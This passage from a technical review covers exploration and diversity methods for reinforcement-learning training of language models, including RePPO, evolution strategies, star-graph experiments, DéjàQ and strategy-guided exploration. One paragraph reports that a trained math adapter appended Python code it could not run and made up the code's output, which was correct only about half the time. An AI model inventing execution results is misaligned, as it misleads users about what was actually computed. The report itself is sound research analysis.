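EliteReplay keeps a file of varied solutions and trains one model on them. Another option is to train several models at once and push them to differ, so that each covers a different kind of solution. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RePPO. The method uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train between 5 and 32 policies, whereas an archive of policies can hold a thousand or more.

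### Scoring a whole population

RePPO needs an objective that rises when the policies improve and when they spread out. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, had already proposed one, Soft QD, that doesn't divide descriptor space into cells. They picture each solution as a lamp at its position in descriptor space. Better solutions are brighter, and the light fades with distance. The Soft QD score adds up the strongest light at each point across the space, so a second lamp in the same place adds nothing unless it is brighter.

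That total is hard to compute, so both papers maximize a simpler quantity that never exceeds it. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

$$S = \sum_{n} f_n - \sum_{i<j} \sqrt{f_i f_j}\; e^{-\lVert b_i - b_j\rVert^2/\ell^2}$$

where $f_n$ is the quality of policy $n$, $b_n$ is its behavior descriptor, and the scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two policies must be before they stop overlapping.

Suppose two policies each have quality 1, and $\ell = 1$. If they behave identically, the score is 2 − 1 = 1, the same as for one policy alone. At a distance of 1, the overlap falls to $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the score rises to 1.63. At a distance of 2, the score is 1.98, and moving further apart than that adds almost nothing. Because of the square root, weak policies barely repel their neighbors, so they can improve before they have to separate.

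### How repulsion becomes a reward

A robot or game policy can't be trained on this objective directly, because the game isn't differentiable. RePPO instead uses descriptors that add up a signal from each step of play. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, one descriptor is average depth, and each step contributes a depth signal between −1 (just below the surface) and +1 (the sea floor). Reinforcement learning can therefore change the descriptor the same way it changes total reward.

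Suppose policy A has an average depth of 0.5 and its only neighbor has an average depth of 1. Both have quality 1, and $\ell$ is 1. Differentiating the overlap gives a push on A's depth of $2e^{-0.25} \times (0.5 - 1)$, or −0.78. A's reward at each step becomes the game reward minus 0.78 times the depth signal, so A gains 0.78 for a step near the surface and loses 0.78 for one at the sea floor. The neighbor gets the opposite push. RePPO recalculates these pushes after each batch of play, limits their size, and considers only the nearest neighbors. Two policies with identical descriptors get no push, so they start to separate only after their descriptors differ by chance.

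The exact gradient also changes the weight on the task reward. For policy $k$ the weight is

$$W_k = 1 - \sum_{i \neq k} \frac{o_{ik}}{2}\,\sqrt{f_i/f_k}$$

Here $o_{ik}$ is the exponential factor from the objective. It equals 1 when policies $i$ and $k$ behave identically and shrinks as their behavior becomes more different.

With five identical policies of equal quality, $W_k$ is 1 − 4/2 = −1, and each policy earns reward for doing the task worse. Policies often bunch together early in training, so this is a practical problem. When Hedayatian and colleagues used the exact weight on a simulated humanoid robot, training collapsed in all three runs. The best policy scored 282 on average, compared with 8,336 when they fixed the weight at 1, as RePPO does.

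The negative weight seems to come from the approximation. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the full Soft QD score never falls when a solution improves. The approximation subtracts an overlap for every pair of solutions. Five identical policies form ten pairs, so their approximate score is 5 − 10 = −5, while their full score, in the same units, is 1. Fixing the weight at 1 therefore departs from the formula but is closer to its purpose.

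### Where repulsion found something better

To measure variety, Hedayatian and colleagues use the *Vendi score*, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviors in a population. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of policies, divides the table by the number of policies $n$, and finds its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The score is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

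The Vendi score of $n$ policies is 1 if they all behave identically and $n$ if they have nothing in common. With the similarity measure used here, two policies at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.37, which gives eigenvalues of 0.68 and 0.32 and a Vendi score of 1.87.

Hedayatian and colleagues trained eight policies on Seaquest for 10 million steps each and repeated this with five random seeds. As a control, they trained eight policies with the same settings but no repulsion. All the control policies patrolled near the sea floor, and the best in each population scored 1,907 on average. Repulsion raised the Vendi score from 1.50 to 4.33 and the average best score to 3,382. In four of the five runs, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored every policy trained without repulsion. The shared-layer archive method of Wang and colleagues reached 511.

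Here, training for diversity led to a strategy that training on reward alone had missed, but this happened in only one of four Atari games. The best scores were close in Boxing (98 with repulsion, 96 without) and Asterix (3,426 and 3,352), and repulsion did slightly worse in Ms. Pac-Man (2,588 and 2,730). It also helped that depth, one of the two features chosen for Seaquest, turned out to matter for the score.

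Repulsion can make the average policy perform much worse. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it raised the Vendi score from 1.04 to 6.02 but cut the mean score from 9,125 to 4,419, because many policies had to adopt slower gaits. The best policy's score fell only from 10,185 to 9,536.

### Five adapters that write differently

For language models, Hedayatian and colleagues trained five *low-rank adapters*, small sets of extra parameters added to one frozen model. An adapter for Qwen3-1.7B has about 35 million parameters, so all five together are about a tenth the size of the model. They trained each adapter with PPO on competition mathematics problems for 100 iterations of 1,024 solutions. They repeated the experiment with Granite-4.1-3B, an open model from IBM.

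Four descriptors measured how much of a solution was Python code, how much was mathematical notation, how much used lists or headings, and how often it included checks of earlier work. Wrong solutions scored zero on all four, for the same reason that most novelty bonuses require a correct answer.

The table covers 1,447 test problems. Pass@40 pools eight samples from each of the five adapters, or takes 40 from the base model.

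| Model and training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@40 (%) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, base model | 32.0 | 69.4 | – |
| Qwen3, independent adapters | 42.3 | 71.3 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3 | 71.5 | 1.85 |
| Granite, base model | 23.3 | 70.4 | – |
| Granite, independent adapters | 56.0 | 79.3 | 1.03 |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0 | 79.1 | 2.57 |

RePPO made the adapters different. A simple classifier correctly identified the source of 82% of solutions from the five Qwen3 adapters, compared with 41% for the independent adapters and 20% for guessing. Asking the base model for five different styles produced much less diversity, with Vendi scores of at most 1.11, and lowered its accuracy.

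But the extra variety did not help the models solve more problems. Pass@40 rose or fell by about three problems, and average accuracy fell by one point on both models. Independent training had already raised pass@40 above the base model's, so there may have been little lost coverage to restore at 40 samples.

The examples in the paper suggest a simpler reason. The adapters differed mostly in presentation, as Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge. One problem asks how many ways six girls and two boys can sit in a row if the boys sit together. All five Qwen3 adapters treated the boys as a single block and multiplied 7! by 2. One put the steps in a numbered list, another wrote plain prose, and a third added Python. On a problem about the area of a triangle, four adapters used Heron's formula and the fifth worked out the height.

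Such a difference can be superficial. The adapter that wrote code included Python in 92% of its solutions, but almost always after it had already finished the problem in prose. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which matched the program's true output only about half the time.

In Seaquest, depth affected how many points a policy could score, whereas using a numbered list doesn't affect which problems a model can solve. RePPO might do better with descriptors that reflect how a problem was solved. Its mathematics allows this, since a descriptor for text can be any number calculated once the response is complete, but someone would still have to choose or learn one that captures strategy.

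Hedayatian and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to show that QD reinforcement learning can scale to fine-tuning language models, although researchers had already used QD methods in 2025 to train adversarial prompt generators.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies also use a population, but they need no descriptor. At each step, the algorithm makes about 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and scores every copy on a set of problems. It then updates the original model:

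$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise added to copy $i$, $N$ is the number of copies, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The weight $z_i$ is copy $i$'s score, normalized across the copies as GRPO normalizes rewards across rollouts. If three copies solve 60%, 50% and 40% of the problems, their weights are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update adds some of the first copy's noise to the model's parameters and subtracts some of the third's. The algorithm then discards all the copies and makes new ones.

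Two papers from August 2026 found that evolution strategies preserve coverage better than GRPO and similar methods. The larger study, *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), trained models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with 32 copies per step. On grade-school mathematics, it compared six Qwen models trained with evolution strategies to the same models trained with GRPO. GRPO usually scored higher on pass@1, the two methods typically tied at about two samples, and evolution strategies scored higher with more samples. The base model never overtook the model trained with evolution strategies at any number of samples tested.

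Three larger runs on competition mathematics compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning models that other groups had released. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, evolution strategies solved 84 problems across three benchmarks that the base model had missed, but failed on 24 that it had solved. The released model solved 52 that the base model had missed and failed on 106 that it had solved. At 32 billion parameters, evolution strategies had a clear lead on only one of the three benchmarks. These comparisons are less controlled than the ones on grade-school problems because the released models were trained with other recipes.

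In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched the computation more carefully, using 32 copies for evolution strategies and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO. They trained three models on grade-school problems and tested them on six benchmarks, including science questions and programming. They also trained a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on harder problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average pass@1 and pass@32, in percent.

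| Model | Base | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had the highest pass@32 in every row, but led the base model by at most 1.8 points. GRPO had the highest pass@1 in every row, and on the 7B model evolution strategies ended with a slightly lower pass@1 than the base model.

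Ba and colleagues also tried switching methods halfway through training. On the distilled model, evolution strategies followed by GRPO reached 52.3% on pass@1 and 79.2% on pass@32, both close to the better method's score. On Llama, the same order gave a pass@32 of 76.5%, lower than GRPO alone. GRPO can evidently undo the coverage that an earlier stage preserved, as it did when Moussa and colleagues trained on their QD archive before using GRPO.

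### Why coverage might survive

Hayes and colleagues attribute their result to flat regions of parameter space. Evolution strategies maximize the average score of the noisy copies, so they favor models in these regions, which still work after small random changes. Hayes and colleagues argue that reaching a flat region does less damage to what the model has already learned. This is plausible, but their experiments compare the models' answers and don't measure how flat the regions are.

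Ba and colleagues instead credit diversity among the copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. One sample from each gives a 91% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for two samples from a single model that succeeds 50% of the time. If the copies that score well on the training problems also tend to solve the test problems, the update could give the model some of this benefit.

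The difficulty is that the update replaces the copies with a single model. Ba and colleagues prove that pass@k improves if the updated model's success rates stay close enough to those of the weighted mixture of copies. This condition is very strict. If the mixture is two points better than the original model, the proof guarantees an improvement at 32 samples only when the average gap in success rates is at most about 0.06 percentage points. Training may well improve pass@k without meeting this condition, but the proof would not explain that improvement.

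Sampling temperature is another possible explanation, separate from flatness and diversity. Hayes and colleagues scored each copy at temperature zero, so it always gave its most likely response. Once that response is correct, raising its probability from 60% to 99% does not improve the score, though it may give some protection against noise. GRPO samples at a temperature of 1 during training, so it does reward that increase, which leaves less probability for other solutions. Running evolution strategies at both temperatures would show how much this matters.

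### Does a population help without pressure to differ?

The copies in evolution strategies seem to be useful mainly for finding a direction for the update. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, using 30 copies per step. Early in training, some copies beat the original model. Partway through, every copy was usually worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

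Dailey and colleagues' explanation is that random noise in billions of dimensions has almost the same length every time, so it harms all the copies by a similar amount, and the remaining differences in score still indicate which directions are better. Averaging 30 copies keeps the useful part of the update and shrinks the random part by a factor of about √30, or 5.5. When they followed only the best copy's direction, scaled down to a normal step, the model improved more slowly. Using less noise produced more copies that beat the original but also slowed training.

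MAP-Elites, by contrast, depends on the individual solutions it keeps. The Sudoku result shows that training can succeed even when no single copy is worth keeping. It doesn't rule out Ba and colleagues' account, since 30 copies that are each worse than the original could still solve more problems between them.

Evolution strategies might also preserve coverage by training the model less. They raised pass@1 less than GRPO did in all four of Ba and colleagues' comparisons. Hayes and colleagues reply that their models were clearly learning, because they came to solve more new problems than models trained with reinforcement learning did. However, Chen and colleagues found that models trained with ordinary RLVR learn to solve most of their new problems early and lose the ability to solve others later. Testing this explanation would require comparing evolution strategies with a GRPO model stopped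 at the same pass@1, which has not been done.

In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) divided 2,000 mathematics problems at random among several adapters and trained each with GRPO on its own share. Nothing in the training explicitly encouraged the adapters to differ. One control was a single adapter trained on all the problems. Another was the same adapter stopped after as many steps as each member of the group had received. Every method drew 160 responses per problem.

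The table gives results for groups of eight on five mathematics and logic benchmarks. Each entry shows coverage (the percentage of problems with at least one correct response), followed by the accuracy of the most common answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 89.6 / 51.3 | 91.7 / 63.8 | 92.8 / 69.5 |
| One adapter, full training | 87.7 / 51.6 | 88.9 / 59.0 | 91.2 / 67.8 |
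| One adapter, stopped early | 90.0 / 53.7 | 91.6 / 63.3 | 92.6 / 69.2 |
| Eight adapters | 89.6 / 54.6 | 91.3 / 63.6 | 92.3 / 68.7 |

A group of eight adapters beat one fully trained adapter on every measure. However, a single adapter stopped early had slightly higher coverage than the group on all three models, with about an eighth of the training compute. Groups of eight or more did better than the early-stopped adapter on the most common answer in six of eight comparisons, and their members kept more of the accuracy gained from training. Training a population can therefore be a good use of a full training budget, but these results are not evidence that it preserves coverage better than stopping early.

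Differences between members may also fade if nothing maintains them. *POETS* (2026) trains several adapters on a shared model. In its best-performing setup, the adapters became almost completely different within the first 5% of training, then slowly converged. The paper treats this convergence as desirable because its goal is one optimal policy. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) selects and mutates training settings across a population. Sixteen members reached higher accuracy than eight, but accuracy rose as policy entropy fell, so the larger population didn't stop its members from narrowing.

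Scoring the group as a whole could train its members to differ without using a descriptor. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) takes one response from each of several adapters and evaluates the set together. If a set received the maximum score whenever it contained a correct response, an adapter could raise the score by solving problems the others miss, but not by solving a problem that another adapter always solves or by changing only its formatting.

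## Tasks on which no attempt earns reward

Training several models to cover different problems still requires at least one of them to solve each problem. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem it always fails, and *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same is true of most existing methods. Such problems can be common. In *SWE-growth* (2026), a model made groups of four attempts at software repair tasks generated by self-play, and all four attempts failed in 47 of 63 groups. Developers can give the model other problems to learn from, or make its attempts at the hard problem more varied.

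### The star graph

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a task whose difficulty can be set exactly. The model gets the edges of a star-shaped graph with numbered nodes, along with the numbers of the center node and the node at the end of one branch. It must write out the path between those two nodes. One small example has three branches of three nodes each, counting the center, and these edges: 81–252, 97–124, 285–182, 97–285, 97–81 and 124–199. The path from 97 to 252 is 97, 81, 252. The hard version has ten branches of ten nodes, and only a completely correct path earns reward.

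Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct has a success rate of about 20% on three-by-three graphs and never solves a ten-by-ten graph. Prakash and Buvanesh trained it on the ten-by-ten graphs with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, using five rollouts per graph. The success rate stayed at zero. It also stayed at zero with three methods intended for sparse rewards, although each of them could train the model to solve three-by-three graphs.

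### Why the other methods had nothing to learn from

VinePPO improves credit assignment by scoring each step of a response separately. It samples three completions starting just before the step and three starting just after it, and the step's advantage is the change in success rate between them. These step rewards are meant to be dense, but they depend on the same final check, so they are all zero when every completion fails, as happened on the hard graphs.

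Rewarding Progress uses a second model, called the prover, to write the endings. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these provers, roughly half of the steps got a nonzero score, but the policy still never succeeded, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The suggested reason is that the provers were too unlike the policy, so a step that was valuable to a prover could be worthless to a policy that didn't know how to continue from it.

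The last method, best-of-N fine-tuning, uses a pass@k objective with $N$ attempts, which might encourage the policy to vary them. If the policy fails with probability $p$, the formula pushes down each wrong response with a weight of

$$g^-(p) = \frac{N(1-p^{N-1})}{1-p^N}$$

Prakash and Buvanesh blame weights that become very large when failure is nearly certain. But in their formula, only the weight on correct responses grows this way. With $N=8$, the weight on wrong responses is always between 7 and 8, before they clip it to 3. The problem was more likely that no sampled response was correct, so training made every sampled response less likely without favoring any particular alternative. Chen and colleagues got useful results from penalizing failures alone, but on mathematics problems, where the model was probably closer to a solution.

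Best-of-N fine-tuning apparently also failed on five-by-five graphs, which plain Dr. GRPO can learn. That makes it a poor stand-in for diversity methods in general. Prakash and Buvanesh also tested no method with a behavior descriptor, an archive or a novelty bonus, so their result does not refute QD search. More varied attempts might help here because the reward is sparse, not deceptive. For example, a descriptor could record which branch an answer follows and how far it gets before the first false edge, though nobody has reported trying this.

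Partial credit can work if it contains information that the final check lacks. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a family of programming puzzles where no rollout passed all the tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed got training started, although complete solutions stayed below 1% in that phase. Later in training, the model suddenly found the key strategy and then solved nearly all the puzzles.

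### Which easier graphs helped

Prakash and Buvanesh then changed the training data instead of the algorithm. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes each, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the ten-by-ten graphs.

Two other mixtures failed. With graphs of two branches of five nodes, the model learned to try two branches and then answer, which is not enough when there are ten. With five branches of two nodes, the path is just the center and then the end, both given in the question. The model solved these by looking up an edge and showed no sign of backtracking on the hard graphs. In both runs the average reward leveled off at about 0.5 because the model had learned only the easy half of the data.

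To solve a five-by-five graph, the model must follow a branch to its end, return to the center and try another. The same routine works on a ten-by-ten graph. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that a policy with this skill is in effect searching over whole moves instead of single tokens, which makes it far more likely to find a correct path. In support of this, one of their provers trained only on five-by-five graphs solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones, so it could already earn reward on the harder task before training on any examples of it.

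A mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, even though two of the easier kinds had been useless on their own. The stepping-stone argument for keeping many alternatives applies to problems here, since the developer didn't need to know in advance which graphs would teach the missing skill. However, the evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result carries over to mathematics or programming.

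### Writing easier versions of real problems

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) uses stronger models to solve a competition problem and break it into easier subproblems, since changing two numbers would not make the problem easier. It then shows the subproblems to a weaker model as worked examples and checks whether they help it solve the original. If they don't, the stronger models try another breakdown.

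A model may not need a stronger teacher to start learning from problems it always fails. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, used mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. One copy of the model wrote practice problems for another copy, and earned reward when the second copy improved on the hard problems. This started learning and avoided the loss of diversity that often occurs when the problem writer's reward doesn't depend on real progress. Whether the practice questions were clear and well structured mattered more than whether their answers were correct.

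The easier problems may not need to be related to the hard one. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared chains of easy, medium and hard versions of the same programming question with unrelated questions of matching difficulty. The chains helped somewhat more with medium and hard questions, but the differences were marginal overall and inconsistent under two of the three training schedules. Much of the benefit may come from having questions of suitable difficulty.

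### DéjàQ, an archive of problems

QD search can also generate the training problems. *SPARQ* (2025) generates them once, before training. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of MAP-Elites throughout training, so the problems change as the model improves.

DéjàQ's archive has eight cells, and the descriptor is the setting of a word problem, such as professional, recreational or scientific. It scores each problem by its *learnability* instead of performance. Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate. A problem solved half the time scores 0.25, one solved 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that is always or never solved scores zero. Learnability is the square of the multiplier $\sigma$ in Bay and Yearick's formula, so DéjàQ favors the problems that give GRPO the largest updates.

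The model in training writes the new problems too. The algorithm picks a high-scoring problem and a cell whose current problems score poorly, and the model rewrites the problem to fit that cell. In one original problem, a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across, or 2,048 minutes in all. One kind of rewrite changes the setting, so the city becomes an experimental field but the numbers and answer stay the same. A second kind adds an irrelevant sentence. A third changes the mathematics, and the model has to work out the new answer itself. In one such version, the fog slows "uniformly" to half its initial speed. The recorded answer of 384 minutes is right if the speed falls evenly over time, but the answer is about 399 if it falls evenly over distance.

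DéjàQ has no independent check on these answers. To filter out wrong ones, it relies mostly on the learnability score, which is near zero when a model rarely matches the reference answer. It also rejects rewrites that are too close to the original wording and regularly returns clean seed problems to the archive. Röpke and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to estimate how many generated problems were invalid. With the untrained model, the share was 22% when only the setting changed and 44% with all three kinds of rewrite. After training, the shares were 36% and 37%. By then, problems with high learnability scores were more likely to be invalid, so the score no longer worked as a filter.

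Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 500 steps with each method, starting from templates for grade-school problems. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Resampling" uses the same archive and scores but draws new problems from the templates instead of rewriting old ones.

| Training | Grade-school problems | With one added clause | With two added clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
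| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| Random templates | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
| Resampling | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| DéjàQ, settings only | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| DéjàQ, all rewrites | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 |

Rewriting templates clearly helped, since choosing learnable templates without rewriting them did not. But both controls left the model worse than before training, so much of DéjàQ's lead over them comes from avoiding that decline. The full method improved on the model's pre-training-run scores by about six points on the first two benchmarks and three on the third. The gain on MATH-500 is well within the margin of error. The runs with rewriting also used more computation.

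None of the controls isolates the effect of diversity. Röpke and colleagues didn't test keeping the most learnable rewrites regardless of setting, so it's unclear whether the eight cells helped. There is some reason to doubt it, because the cells separate problems by their story. In the star-graph experiment, the helpful problems were those that required the right search routine, and changing a problem's story, such as by moving a fog bank from a city to a field, doesn't change the routine it requires.

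DéjàQ also wasn't designed for problems with no successes, which have zero learnability and lose their place in the archive. It might reach them gradually, as the model improves and harder rewrites become learnable. The experiments don't test this, since the model could already solve most of the benchmark problems.

### Sampling a strategy before acting

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, vary the attempts while keeping the problems fixed. Their method, SGE, has the policy write a short strategy before each action. SGE samples the strategy at a high temperature, usually 1.2, and everything after it at about 0.7.

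In one phone task, the model must save a note as a .txt file, which requires opening a menu next to the file name. In sixteen ordinary samples, the model tapped slightly different points on the existing file extension. When it tried varied strategies, it tapped several parts of the dialog box, and one tap opened the menu. Raising the temperature of the whole response would mostly have added noise to the tap locations.

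SGE also keeps up to 32 earlier strategies at a time. In about a quarter of attempts, it gives the model a strategy that failed on the same task and prompts it to criticize that strategy and write a better one. In one programming problem, the model had to find where two people can meet if each may only move right, to a taller building. The failed strategy covered only buildings to the right of both people, so it missed cases where one person can move to the other's building. The next strategy corrected this. SGE can therefore build on a particular failure, like novelty search but unlike a novelty bonus.

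The clearest result comes from 606 hard programming problems. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved 69% of them at least once in 2,048 attempts, and by then doubling the number of attempts no longer helped. After training, SGE reached a pass@1 of 73%, compared with 64% for the best competing method. An average of 73% requires the trained model to solve at least 73% of the problems some of the time, including at least 24 or so that the base model never solved. The budgets were comparable, with SGE and GRPO each making roughly 1,700 attempts per problem over their first 1,000 updates.

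Looking only at the successes can easily inflate claims like this. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) selected eight problems that two models had failed 16 times each and a third had solved at least once. The third model's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those samples but only 3.6% with 256 samples, because the selection had favored lucky successes. Szot and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all 606 problems. The base model may still be able to solve some of the 24, but so rarely that 2,048 attempts missed it. Mixed temperatures also raised the base model's pass@16 without any training, so the 69% is a limit on ordinary sampling but perhaps not on what the model could do.

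SGE's pass@1 also exceeded the base model's limit in a simulated household. On phone and app tasks, SGE exceeded the limit only with repeated attempts, and the training sets had only 26 and 36 tasks. On new tasks, SGE beat GRPO in all four environments, including programming (29.2% against 22.0%) and phone tasks (36.7% against 21.9%).

In the programming experiment, Szot and colleagues also tested a novelty bonus, adapted from the RND bonus of Gao and colleagues, which rewards unusual failures. It raised entropy but did worse than plain GRPO and didn't get past the base model's limit. In this experiment, varying the strategy worked better than rewarding unfamiliar output.

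Removing either the mixed temperatures or the reflection made SGE worse, and reflecting on failures helped more than reflecting on successes. Part of the benefit of reflecting on failures may not come from diversity, because in programming the prompt also includes the errors and failed tests from the earlier attempt, which GRPO sees only within a single two-step attempt. SGE also needs a fairly capable model, since success stayed near zero with or without it at 600 million parameters.

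### Hints from another model

In *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) get the strategies from GPT-4o-mini instead of the policy. It writes two short hints for each mathematics problem, such as "Generating functions" and "Parity of sums". Half the rollouts get one of these hints, and the rest get none. A second term in the objective trains the policy to produce the successful responses without the hint, as Dilkes and colleagues do with their instructions.

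With eight rollouts per problem, this method, NudgeRL, averaged 48.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for GRPO. GRPO scored 48.7% with 32 rollouts, so the hints raised the score about as much as quadrupling the rollouts did, while using roughly a third of the training compute. Each result comes from one random seed, and Dilkes and colleagues found a similar gain that shrank as they added seeds.

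The hints seem to work by adding variety. Two hints chosen at random gave better results than either the two that had most improved the model's pass@16 or hints the model wrote for itself. GPT-4o-mini could not solve about a third of a sample of the training problems in 16 attempts, so it often gave hints for problems it could not solve itself.

NudgeRL offers little evidence about problems the base model can't solve. In the one case Lee and colleagues examine, the NudgeRL-trained model found the area of a quadrilateral in 6 of 32 attempts, all by the shoelace formula, which uses the coordinates of the corners. The GRPO-trained model failed all 32 times, but Lee and colleagues report no attempts by the base model. They say they aim to diversify exploration where success is already attainable.

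### Varied problems or varied solutions

For tasks the model never solves, there is stronger evidence for changing the problems than for varying the solutions. Changing the problems took the star-graph experiment from zero to reliable success with the same algorithm, and it let Sundaram and colleagues start learning on mathematics problems with no successes in 128 attempts. SGE's 24 or more programming problems are good evidence for varying solutions on a realistic task, but SGE still has to produce a success before GRPO can reinforce it, and it began with a model that could solve most of the set.

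The evidence for varying the problems mainly supports choosing problems of suitable difficulty, though. One kind of easier graph was enough if it was the right kind, and variety helped because it removed the need to guess which kind that was. DéjàQ is the only one of these methods that uses QD search during training, but its results don't show that its diversity matters. SGE provides stronger evidence that diversity itself helps, because its comparison with GRPO used the same problems and changed how the model varied its attempts.

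The star graph would be a good place to test QD search over problems directly, since the number of branches and their length already form a grid. An archive could start with the smallest graphs, keep the most learnable ones in each cell, and make larger graphs from them. A control that kept the most learnable graphs without using cells would show whether the grid helps the model reach the ten-by-ten graph sooner.

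## Rewards that lead away from better solutions

A reward can mislead training as well as fail to guide it. The distance reward in the maze was deceptive, but reaching the goal still earned the highest score. If an unwanted solution earns as much as the intended one, the objective is wrong, and even a perfect search might settle on the unwanted solution. Language-model training has produced clear cases of wrong objectives, but there is much less evidence of deceptive rewards.

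### Within a single problem

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 gives every wrong response the same score. A proof with one slip and a page of nonsense both get zero, so neither earns partial credit that could draw the policy away from correct responses. In the toy policy with one logit per response, the gradient is $\pi_i(1-J)$ for a correct response, which is never negative, and $-\pi_i J$ for a wrong one, which is never positive. Every correct response earns the maximum reward, so training can't favor a correct response over a higher-scoring one.

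Training can still settle on one of several equally good solutions, as when strategy A began to replace strategy B. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) describes the same narrowing in diffusion language models, which can generate the same text in different ways. The model loses variety in these cases, but the reward isn't leading it away from a better solution.

### Across many problems

Rewards can become deceptive when the same parameters are used for many problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and the policy can't tell them apart. A quick method solves every easy problem and no hard ones, so its average reward is 0.5. A general method would solve every problem with practice, but at first the policy makes so many mistakes with it that it succeeds only 20% of the time on both kinds.

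If the policy uses each method half the time, its average reward is 0.35. The gradient raises the quick method's logit by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.35), or 0.075, and lowers the general method's by the same amount, so the general method gets less practice. Unless it improves fast enough to overtake the quick method, training ends with an average reward of 0.5 when 1 was possible, even though every reward was accurate.

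A policy could avoid this by recognizing the hard problems and using a different method for them. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found signs that policies become worse at treating problems separately. As training went on, updates increasingly affected responses to problems outside the batch, and correct solutions written by the base model became less likely.

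Qwen2.5-Math models solve some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. At first, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on the Minerva test set. Training shifted the models toward ordinary language on both sets. For the 1.5B model, pass@1 on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0%, but pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 65.1%.

This resembles the example of the quick and general methods, but it may only show that the training and test problems favored different methods. To show that the reward was deceptive, someone would have to train a copy of the model that always writes code and find that it ends with a higher reward on the training problems than the original.

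In a later paper, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, an overlapping team (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removed the easy problems from training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on different parts of a mathematics dataset. The table gives pass@128 in percent.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
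| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Training only on hard problems avoided most of the loss in coverage, but the model barely improved on those problems. If the only obstacle had been easy problems crowding out hard ones, removing the easy ones should have helped more. Low success rates seem to have been the main obstacle, which is closer to a problem of sparse reward than of deception.

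A loss of variety is therefore not enough to show that GRPO gets stuck in local optima. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim about models that take images and text. They found that variety among responses dropped sharply in the first 20 training steps. However, their illustration of a policy settling on one peak of the reward and missing others is conceptual, and they did not measure those peaks.

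### Research ideas that became safer

Rewards with many possible values can mislead a search more easily because they rank imperfect attempts. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B to propose research ideas. Another model turned each idea into code, and a computing cluster ran it.

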